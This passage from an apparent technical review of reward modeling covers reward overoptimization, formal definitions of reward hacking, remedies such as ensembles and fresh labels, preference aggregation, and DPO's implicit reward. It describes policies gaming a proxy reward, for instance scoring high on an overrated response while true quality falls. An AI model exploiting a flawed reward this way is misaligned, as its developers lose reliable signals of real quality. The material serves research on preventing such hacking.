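To find out which case applies, the researchers looked at two openly available reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, which suggests light tails, but its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for texts with extreme scores found none worth exploiting, since a policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.

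If light tails and independence prevent overoptimization, and these reward models have light tails, then the decline Gao reported needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think errors and quality are not independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. They acknowledge that a stronger search might still find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have them. Capping the reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading system with a capped reward has no incentive to avoid very large losses.

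### When a proxy can never mislead

A safer approach would be to find a proxy that is safe to optimize without limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the functions rank in opposite order:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J is a policy's expected total reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

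In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which earns a higher true reward. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't choose rooms at random. If it can, this proxy becomes hackable too. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 from both reward functions, while always cleaning the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy reward.

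Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This holds even among policies that score close to the best possible proxy reward. But for a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward.

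A language model assigns probabilities to its responses, so the negative result applies to it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend training a policy on them in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment. But their definition of hackability is very strict, because it counts a reversed pair of policies even if training would never reach either one or the true difference between them is tiny. Hackable rewards may therefore work well in practice, as long as optimization is limited.

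*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by its result: optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but ending up with less true reward than that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict and uses it to prove that a repaired reward function is safe. In the best-of-n example above, overoptimization begins at a KL divergence of 6.2, but hacking by this definition begins only at 25, when the gold score drops below its starting value.

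### Replications, and how far more data helps

Several teams have reproduced the rise and fall with other models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found it with Meta's OPT models, using a proxy with 1.3 billion weights and a gold model with 6.7 billion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth and found that Gao's reinforcement learning formula also fits training without a separate reward model.

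In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the question Gao's team had left open, namely how the peak depends on the amount of data. They start from a simple model in which the true quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, they prove that

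gain ≤ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))) standard deviations

Because of the term with K, gold scores at first rise with the square root of the KL divergence. The same term limits Gao's a to about 1.41 in this setting, even for a perfect reward model. The term with M comes from the number of responses that raters have seen. Responses are assumed to be unrelated, so M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about the others. Choosing the best of N normal draws gains about √(2 log N) standard deviations, so the benefit of more comparisons grows very slowly. The permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of M, because a smaller limit leaves information unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

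A real reward model does generalize to unseen responses, so the formula needed an experimental test. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). They found the peak gold score each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. If the peak score were proportional to √(log M), increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

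A curve based on log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0%, too close to tell which curve was better. With larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The pattern held when the team added noise that changed a third of the labels, though the fits were looser. The study used best-of-n sampling and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses instead of reinforcement learning, and all its labels came from the gold model. The law has yet to be tested with trained policies and human raters.

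### Ensembles and averaged weights

Researchers usually test a remedy by freezing the reward model, training a fresh policy on it and tracking the policy's gold score, much as Ibarz's team did with Atari scores. Held-out accuracy can't replace this test because it measures the reward model only on responses like those in the comparisons.

Ibarz's team had dropped its ensemble of reward models because it brought no improvement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried ensembles again, this time as protection against exploitation. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting weights for the output layer and a different order of the data. They combined the five scores in three ways:

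- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose the five models give one response scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 6.8, and all give another response 2.5. The first response has the higher mean, 3.0 to 2.5, because of a single outlier. The second has the higher worst-case score, 2.5 to 1.9, and the higher uncertainty-weighted score, 2.5 to 1.2 with λ = 0.5.

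The team used a gold reward model with 7 billion weights and proxy reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. With 44-million-weight proxies and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The team saw no overoptimization when they used the ensemble's worst-case or uncertainty-weighted score, but they did see it with the mean score when labels were noisy.

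In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing it took a penalty of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse. An ensemble of four or five models was enough, and ensembles still helped when the proxy reward models were larger or trained on more data.

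An ensemble detects an error only if its members disagree. If they all overrate long answers, even the lowest score is too high, and the variance stays small. Models that share a pretrained network and a dataset are likely to share such errors. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Running five reward models also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* puts three output layers on one shared network, which performed about as well as three separate models. In *WARM* (2024), Alexandre Ramé and colleagues instead average the weights of several reward models into a single network, so scoring a response takes no more compute than with one model. But the averaged network gives only one score, so it can't be used to detect disagreement among the original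 models, and averaging can't remove an error they all share.

### Fresh labels

New comparisons can also correct shared errors, just as continued feedback corrected exploits in the Atari games. After its early reward model failed, Stiennon's team added new comparisons to its final training set, including more than 8,000 between summaries from two policies trained on the early model.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit with their reinforcement learning formula. Suppose developers split training into k rounds, each covering an equal share of the distance d, and train a new reward model before each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score increases by

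b × d × log k

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, one round up to the peak gives 1.48. Two rounds over the same total distance give 2.50, because each stops well before its own peak. The team derived this gain but didn't measure it, and it can't continue indefinitely as rounds are added. Fresh labels don't change the loss from random noise.

Collecting fresh labels during training requires more human work in every round. Coste's team collected all its comparisons before training, so it is still unclear how much an ensemble helps when labels are fresh.

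### Scoring several qualities at once

Another approach is to give the reward model more information about each response. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two output layers on a shared network. One produces an ordinary score and learns from comparisons. The other predicts ratings for separate attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The loss adds the two tasks together:

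loss = Bradley-Terry loss + Σ_i (q_i − s_i)²

where s_i is the rating for attribute i and q_i is the prediction. The two parts can use different prompts and responses, which matters because attribute ratings are scarce. The researchers combined 80,000 comparisons with a dataset of about 20,000 rated responses.

Predicting the attributes forces the shared network to represent distinctions that a choice between two responses doesn't show. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a high ordinary score then guarantees a minimum average attribute rating. The policy can therefore train on the ordinary score alone, which requires running only one reward model.

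They tested the method with policies of 2 billion weights and a gold model of 7 billion. When the training prompts resembled those in the reward model's data, the gold score rose and then fell during reinforcement learning with a standard reward model, but kept rising with the combined model. With unfamiliar prompts, an existing remedy that also trains the reward model to generate text raised the gold score in reinforcement learning but lowered it in best-of-n sampling. Another existing remedy, which separates length from quality, did the reverse. The combined model raised the gold score in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling.

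Joint training was essential. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models, one for comparisons and one for attributes, did worse in best-of-n sampling than the comparison model alone, because the attribute model was too weak. Joint training also improved accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, where the combined model's ordinary score averaged 71.0, compared with 64.2 for a standard model trained on the same 40,000 comparisons.

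The best-of-n tests went only up to n = 405, a KL divergence of 5, while Coste's team went to 8.4 and Gao's to 10, so a decline could still begin at a divergence above 5. The method also needs people or a language model to rate the attributes, and a policy can exploit any quality that the ratings leave out.

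## 2022 to 2026: what comparisons can and cannot reveal about preferences

In the experiments with gold reward models, one scoring function produced every label, so there was a correct function for the smaller models to learn. Human comparisons may not come from a single function. Even when they do, several reward functions can predict exactly the same choices, and more data won't show which one is right.

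### Reward functions that predict the same choices

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of a given kind. They then asked whether all the remaining functions lead to the same best policy, since the ambiguity is harmless if they do.

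One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds this amount to the reward for each step:

γ × h(next situation) − h(current situation)

The function h assigns any number to each situation, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a complete course of behavior, the added terms cancel except for h of the starting situation. If h is the same for every possible start, all totals shift by the same amount, so neither the comparisons nor the best policy changes. The safe version of the boat-race reward, in which the boat loses as much reward for going backward as it gained for going forward, is shaping of this kind.

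Comparisons of short clips reveal more because a clip can begin and end anywhere, so the h terms no longer cancel. Skalse and colleagues prove that if raters compare clips of every length and make mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, unlimited data determine the reward for every step that can occur.

Raters' mistakes are necessary for this result. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action and a gamble. In a scaled-down version, the safe action earns 0, and the gamble has an even chance of earning 1.1 or −1. The gamble is slightly better on average, but it would be worse than the safe action if the win were worth 0.9. In both cases, a rater who never errs ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so the choices can't show whether to gamble.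 A Bradley-Terry rater, who sometimes errs, picks the win over the safe result 75% of the time if the win is worth 1.1 and 71% if it is worth 0.9, and picks the safe result over the loss 73% of the time. These frequencies show whether the possible gain is larger than the possible loss, and therefore whether the gamble is better.

The reliability of this information depends on how accurate the assumption about mistakes is. If raters instead erred 10% of the time, however large the gap, the frequencies would reveal only the order.

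Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of data, except error-free comparisons, are good enough for finding the best policy if the environment stays the same. A change of environment is a bigger problem for methods that learn from demonstrations. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and 0 explain a person's choice of this action as well as rewards of 5 and 5 do, but they can imply different choices once the first outcome becomes certain. Comparing the outcomes directly can distinguish these cases, though comparisons still give no information about situations that nobody could reach during data collection.

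These theorems assume unlimited data. With limited data, a reward model can have a tiny average error and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose a reward model overrates one response by 10 and scores all the others correctly. If that response makes up 1 in 10,000 of the responses in its data, its average error is 0.001, but a policy that maximizes the score may produce only that response.

If every response appears in the data with a probability of at least p, and the average error is ε, then the highest-scoring response is guaranteed to be at most ε/p worse than the best one. This is because the errors on any two responses add up to at most ε/p. In this example, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 0.1 would require an average error of at most 0.00001. For text, p is so close to zero that the guarantee is useless.

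Limiting how much training can raise the probability of any response works better. If no response becomes more than c times as probable as it was in the data, the average error on the policy's own responses is at most c × ε. With c = 100, this bound is 0.1 in the example. A KL penalty doesn't enforce such a limit, because rare responses can still become far more common, as in Kwa's examples.

### What people judge in a clip

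Christiano's formula assumes that raters prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues doubt this. In one of their examples, a simulated traveler loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Suppose two clips each start four steps from the goal and last two steps. The traveler walks toward the goal in the first clip and away from it in the second. Both clips total −2, so the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, although most people would surely prefer the first.

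Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, meaning how much a clip's decisions cost compared with the best possible ones. If luck plays no part in the task,

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁)

where R is the clip's total reward and V is the most reward that the traveler can still earn from a given situation. The first clip ends two steps from the goal, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. The second ends six steps away and has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of choices will favor the first clip. Similarly, it favors a car that escapes a crash with a scrape over one that is speeding toward a wall but hasn't hit it yet. In tasks that involve luck, Knox and colleagues define regret by the quality of the decision, so buying a lottery ticket remains a bad choice even when the ticket wins.

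The regret model can also distinguish between reward functions that differ only by a constant at each step. If every step earns +1 instead of −1, two clips of equal length still have the same difference in total reward, so Christiano's formula predicts the same choices. But the best policy now avoids the goal forever to keep collecting points. Under the regret model, walking toward the goal is now a mistake, so the predicted choices change. Developers who keep the summed-reward model can avoid the problem by making every attempt the same length, since the constant then adds the same amount to every total.

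Knox and colleagues tested whether a regret model or a summed-reward model better describes people's preferences. They recruited participants through Amazon's crowdwork site and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

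With about 18 to 90 preferences, reward functions learned with the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than those learned with the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, reward functions from both models always did. The team had collected part of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those data, that model did worse than a policy that moved at random. But the participants knew the true rewards and could see the whole map, so good decisions were easier to recognize than in most real tasks.

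The regret model is also harder to fit. V depends on the best policy for the reward function being learned, so in principle the program would have to solve the task again after every update. Knox and colleagues approximated V from a set of policies they had prepared in advance.

Developers who keep the simpler summed-reward model may not lose much. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but a developer fits summed reward. The number learned for each step is then the negative of its regret. With an exact fit, the best actions would get 0 and all others less than 0, so a policy that maximized the total would still choose the best actions. And if two complete attempts start from the same situation and chance doesn't affect the outcome, the two models make identical predictions. Comparisons of two finished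 answers to one prompt meet these conditions, but comparisons of clips that cover only part of a task, such as an agent's first ten actions, do not.

### One score for raters who disagree

A single reward model trained on many people's choices has to combine them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, or a passing mood. They prove that the ordinary fit combines choices by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others.

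Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If developers sample all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives B a score of 1.55, A a score of 1.24 and C a score of 0:

| Comparison | Raters who choose the first | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fit ranks B first although a majority prefers A to B. Training raises a response's score when it wins more often than predicted and lowers it when it wins less often, so the scores settle where each response's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. A wins 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B wins 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and C wins 0.4. The response with the most wins therefore gets the highest score, even if it loses a direct comparison.

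B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. Whether B is better overall depends on how strongly people feel, which their choices don't show. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. If mentioning the grants makes the answer 1 point worse for 80% of users and 10 points better for the other 20%, the average effect is +1.2, but 80% of comparisons go against mentioning them. If the answer were only 1 point better for the 20%, the average would be −0.6 and the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from such data.

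They also show that the ordinary fit does recover it when hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response. Passing moods may come close to this. The grants don't, because they matter a great deal to some users and hardly at all to others.

The result also depends on which responses raters see. If they never see C, A beats B in 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Voting theorists have long known this problem. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow required, among other things, that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two. He proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings meets all his requirements unless one person dictates the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) starts from this theorem in applying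 voting theory to human feedback.

People can also manipulate the Borda count by answering insincerely. If the 60% who favor A pretend to rank the responses A, C, B, the totals become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so A comes first. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to do this, but an organized group of users might have a reason to.

### Two requirements from voting theory

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that when people disagree because their values differ, developers should judge a fitting method by the properties of its results. They test two such properties:

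- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers one response to another, the reward model ranks it higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to express that ranking, the model adopts it.

The 60/40 example violates the second property because majorities support the ranking A, B, C. It satisfies the first, as does every Bradley-Terry fit in which each response can have its own score and all pairs are sampled equally. Ge and colleagues show that the first property is no longer guaranteed when the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is when developers train only the last layer of a reward model.

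Suppose the features are detail and politeness. Response C has neither, B has one unit of each, and A has two units of detail and one of politeness. Three quarters of raters want more of both and rank the responses A, B, C. The rest want less detail, don't care about politeness, and rank them C, B, A. The best-fitting reward model gives detail a weight of 0.76 and politeness a weight of 0. A new response has 0.1 less detail than C and 0.2 more politeness. Both groups prefer it to C, the first because the added politeness outweighs the lost detail and the second because it is less detailed, but the reward model scores it 0.076 below C.

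Ge and colleagues prove that such failures can occur with the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of similar losses, even when the raters have ranked every response. Using only the majority preference on each pair restores majority consistency, but every method that uses only this information violates Pareto optimality in some cases.

Their proposal starts from the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in majority votes. In the 60/40 example, A beats two, B beats one and C beats none. If no set of feature weights produces the full Copeland ranking, the method fills the ranking one place at a time. For each place, it picks the response with the highest Copeland score that some set of weights can put there, and it never reverses a unanimous preference. The result has both properties, and a computer can find it efficiently.

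Ge and colleagues present this as theory and didn't train a language model with it. The method requires the majority's choice on every pair, while real datasets contain a few comparisons per person. It also determines only the order of the responses, which isn't enough for training with a KL penalty. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a practical version that handles incomplete preferences, though it still covers only weighted sums of features. On both artificial and real data, this algorithm violated the two properties less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model.

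### Preferences that run in a circle

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes three equally common types of people and three responses, X, Y and Z. The first type prefers Y to X, the second X to Z, and the third Z to Y, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. If people choose at random when indifferent, Y beats X, X beats Z, and Z beats Y, each by two to one. Giving each response a single score can't express this, because Y would have to score higher than X, X higher than Z, and Z higher than Y. Each response wins equally often overall, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

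If the first type makes up 30% of the population and the others 35% each, X gets a slightly higher score than Y and Z. A policy trained to maximize that score alone would always answer X, even though people choose Y over X 65% of the time.

Munos and colleagues replace the score with a preference function, a network that reads two responses and predicts the probability that a random person prefers the first. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats:

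π* = the policy π with the highest value of: minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

Here P(π over π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. The best policy is a Nash equilibrium strategy in a game between two policies, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the 30/35/35 population, this policy answers X 35% of the time, Y 35% and Z 30%. A small change in the population changes these shares only slightly, while the policy trained on scores can switch abruptly from one response to another.

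According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), this solution corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. It doesn't protect minorities in general. In the 60/40 example, A beats both other responses, so the equilibrium policy always answers A, even though 40% rank it last.

During training, the policy and an opponent each generate a response. The reward is the predicted probability that the policy's response is preferred, minus a KL penalty. Munos and colleagues use a blend of the current and starting policies as the opponent. They prove that the method converges for policies simple enough to store as a table.

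Munos and colleagues tested their approach on summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best of 12 variants beat a policy trained on an ordinary reward model 59.8% of the time, while plain self-play, in which the policy competes only with itself, beat it 48.9% of the time. The researchers say the experiment doesn't show that their approach is better, because the two approaches used different learned models and they didn't tune the settings carefully.

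Another advantage of a preference function is that, with unlimited data, its prediction for a pair doesn't depend on which other responses the raters saw, so developers could keep it when the policy changes and add data. However, it is less convenient to use, because ranking 16 responses takes 16 scores from a reward model but 120 judgments from a preference function to compare every pair. It is also unclear how often cycles occur in practice. Researchers have long disagreed about whether individuals have circular preferences, though a population can have them even if no individual does. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes another way to train on pairwise preferences that keeps the cycles.

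### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues responded to hidden context with a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability of a choice is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. A large s indicates that people judge the response very differently. A second version predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores.

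They tested both on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, without telling the network which goal a rater had used. In the first version, the responses explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data indicated that information was missing from the model's input.

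This information can make a system more cautious. Suppose a harmful but helpful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is −2.7, compared with −0.2 for the refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this rule to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

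| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, using the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

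Predicting a range made the model safer only when combined with the cautious rule, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two points. The researchers tested the reward models' scores and didn't train a policy on them. Caution is also sometimes wrong. Users disagree about the Pell Grant advice, so a rule that avoids disagreement would drop it too.

### Separate scores for groups and individuals

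Another option is to learn different scores for different people. This requires data that identify the rater, but the usual record of a prompt and two responses lacks this information. PRISM, the dataset from which Liu and colleagues took the question about the South African president, includes survey answers from the people who gave the feedback.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, describe earlier methods that group raters with similar preferences and train a reward model for each group. Another method trains a compromise policy that does as well as possible for the worst-off group. Developers usually have to fix the groups in advance and retrain when new kinds of users arrive. Separate scores for each group also don't settle decisions that apply to everyone, such as which dangerous questions an assistant should refuse.

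Sun and colleagues instead gave a network a few of a new person's choices as part of its input and had it predict the next one, with no further training. They prove that a simplified network of this kind can stay biased however many choices it is given. It applies a fixed linear rule to the average of the choices, but that average doesn't grow in proportion to the strength of a preference. If agreement with a preference counts as +1 and disagreement as −1, doubling the score gap from 1.1 to 2.2 raises the average from 0.5 to only 0.8. The bias comes from the network's design, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to enough of the same person's choices would recover the preferences.

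Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, with suitable units of time,

score gap = ½ × (average choice) / (average response time)

Doubling the gap from 1.1 to 2.2 shortens the average response time by 20%, which is exactly enough for the ratio to double.

In a simulation with GPT-2, adding response times lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 90.5% for people like those in the training data but raised it from 69.4% to 87.5% for people unlike them. Sun and colleagues then used real choices by 42 people between pairs of foods. Given 16 choices from an unfamiliar group, the network predicted further choices with 70.5% accuracy with response times and 63.1% without them. Given four choices, the figures were 60.5% and 58.1%.

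Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to measure reliably. This is harder when people compare two chatbot answers than when they choose between snacks, because people spend much of the time reading, and a long answer takes longer to read whatever they think of it.

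## 2023 to 2025: training on comparisons without a separate reward model

Developers normally fit a reward model to preference comparisons and then train a policy with that model. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues merged these two stages in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO relies on the claim that every trained policy already contains a reward function, which anyone can compute from the policy's probabilities.

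### From a reward to a policy and back

The derivation starts from the usual objective, the reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. If a policy can assign any probabilities it likes to the possible responses, the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_start(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of π_start(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no policy does better, rewrite the objective for one prompt as

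average reward − penalty = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence between π and π* is never negative and is zero only if they are identical.

Suppose only two responses, A and B, are possible. The starting model gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the reward is 0 for A and 0.2 for B. With β = 0.1, the products are 0.8 for A and 0.2 × e² = 1.48 for B. Their sum, Z, is 2.28, so the best policy picks A 35% of the time and B 65% of the time.

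Researchers already knew this formula but could seldom use it, because for text Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_start(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Without its last term, the formula gives 0.12 for B and −0.08 for A in the example, which is the correct gap of 0.2. The last term is the same for both responses because it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the unknown Z(x) cancels. Putting the remaining term into the ordinary reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

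loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_c | x) / π_start(y_c | x)) − β log(π(y_r | x) / π_start(y_r | x)))

The quantity β log(π / π_start) is the implicit reward. If log(π / π_start) is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, training has made the chosen response 7.4 times as probable as it was and the rejected one a twentieth as probable. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3. The gap is 0.5, so the predicted preference for the chosen response is σ(0.5), or 62%, and the loss is 0.47.

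Each update makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. As with a scalar reward model, the size of the update is proportional to the probability assigned to the opposite preference, which is 38% in this example. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the policy could degenerate.

A scalar reward model predicts a 75% preference when the two responses' rewards differ by 1.1. For DPO with β = 0.1, the same prediction requires the log-ratios between the trained model and the reference model to differ by 11, so the odds between the two responses must change by a factor of about 60,000. If both responses have 100 tokens, this requires only raising the probability of each token in the preferred response by about 5.5% and lowering it by about the same amount in the other.

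Expressing the reward this way doesn't restrict which preferences the method can learn. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, adding a term that depends only on the prompt turns any reward function into an implicit reward. This term makes Z(x) equal 1 for every prompt, so DPO also sets the reward's zero point for each prompt, which comparisons don't determine.

### What the method saves and gives up

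DPO adjusts the policy using the probabilities of stored responses under the policy and the starting model. It requires no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO with a classifier standing in for human raters, which picked the more positive of two movie-review continuations. At every KL divergence from the starting model, DPO earned a higher classifier score than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO was trained with that score as its reward. The two methods have the same optimal policy, so PPO must have fallen short of it. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, and human raters chose DPO's over PPO's in 58% of comparisons. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36%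 of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. The largest policies had about 6 billion weights.

In exchange, the policy learns only from responses that someone has already compared. With a separate reward model, developers can also train the policy on new prompts without new labels and reuse the reward model for another policy.

### The implicit reward on unfamiliar responses

Developers can also use an implicit reward to score new responses, but it tends to be less reliable than a scalar reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds on the same comparisons, starting from models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The two were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons from the training dataset. On data from other sources, the scalar model was more accurate in over 90% of the head-to-head tests, and the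 implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at most.

The difference affected the policies trained with these scores. Lin and colleagues used iterative DPO, in which the policy answers new prompts, a reward model labels the answers, and DPO trains on the new pairs. After one ordinary round of DPO, the policy won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4. Two further rounds raised this to 13.9% when a scalar reward model labeled the answers, and to 11.1% when the implicit reward was used instead.

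In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause. The two kinds of model can share the same data, loss and starting network, and differ only in how they compute the reward. A scalar model computes it from the hidden state for the whole response, which largely reflects meaning. If two responses have similar hidden states, an update that raises the score of one also raises the score of the other. An implicit reward model computes it from the probabilities of the particular tokens in the response. Making "yes" more probable as the next word takes probability away from "sure", so an update in favor of one answer can lower the reward of a paraphrase.

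Razin and colleagues prove that in an extreme case, where responses are one token long and the hidden states stay fixed, the implicit reward does no better than guessing on tokens absent from the training data, while a scalar model can rank them correctly. They then trained both kinds of reward model to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds ranked the responses perfectly in their original wording. On paraphrases, the scalar models were still always right, but the implicit rewards were right only 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

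With ordinary datasets and six models of 1 to 8 billion weights, the pattern was less one-sided:

| Training data | Test data | Scalar reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Held-out math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
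| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

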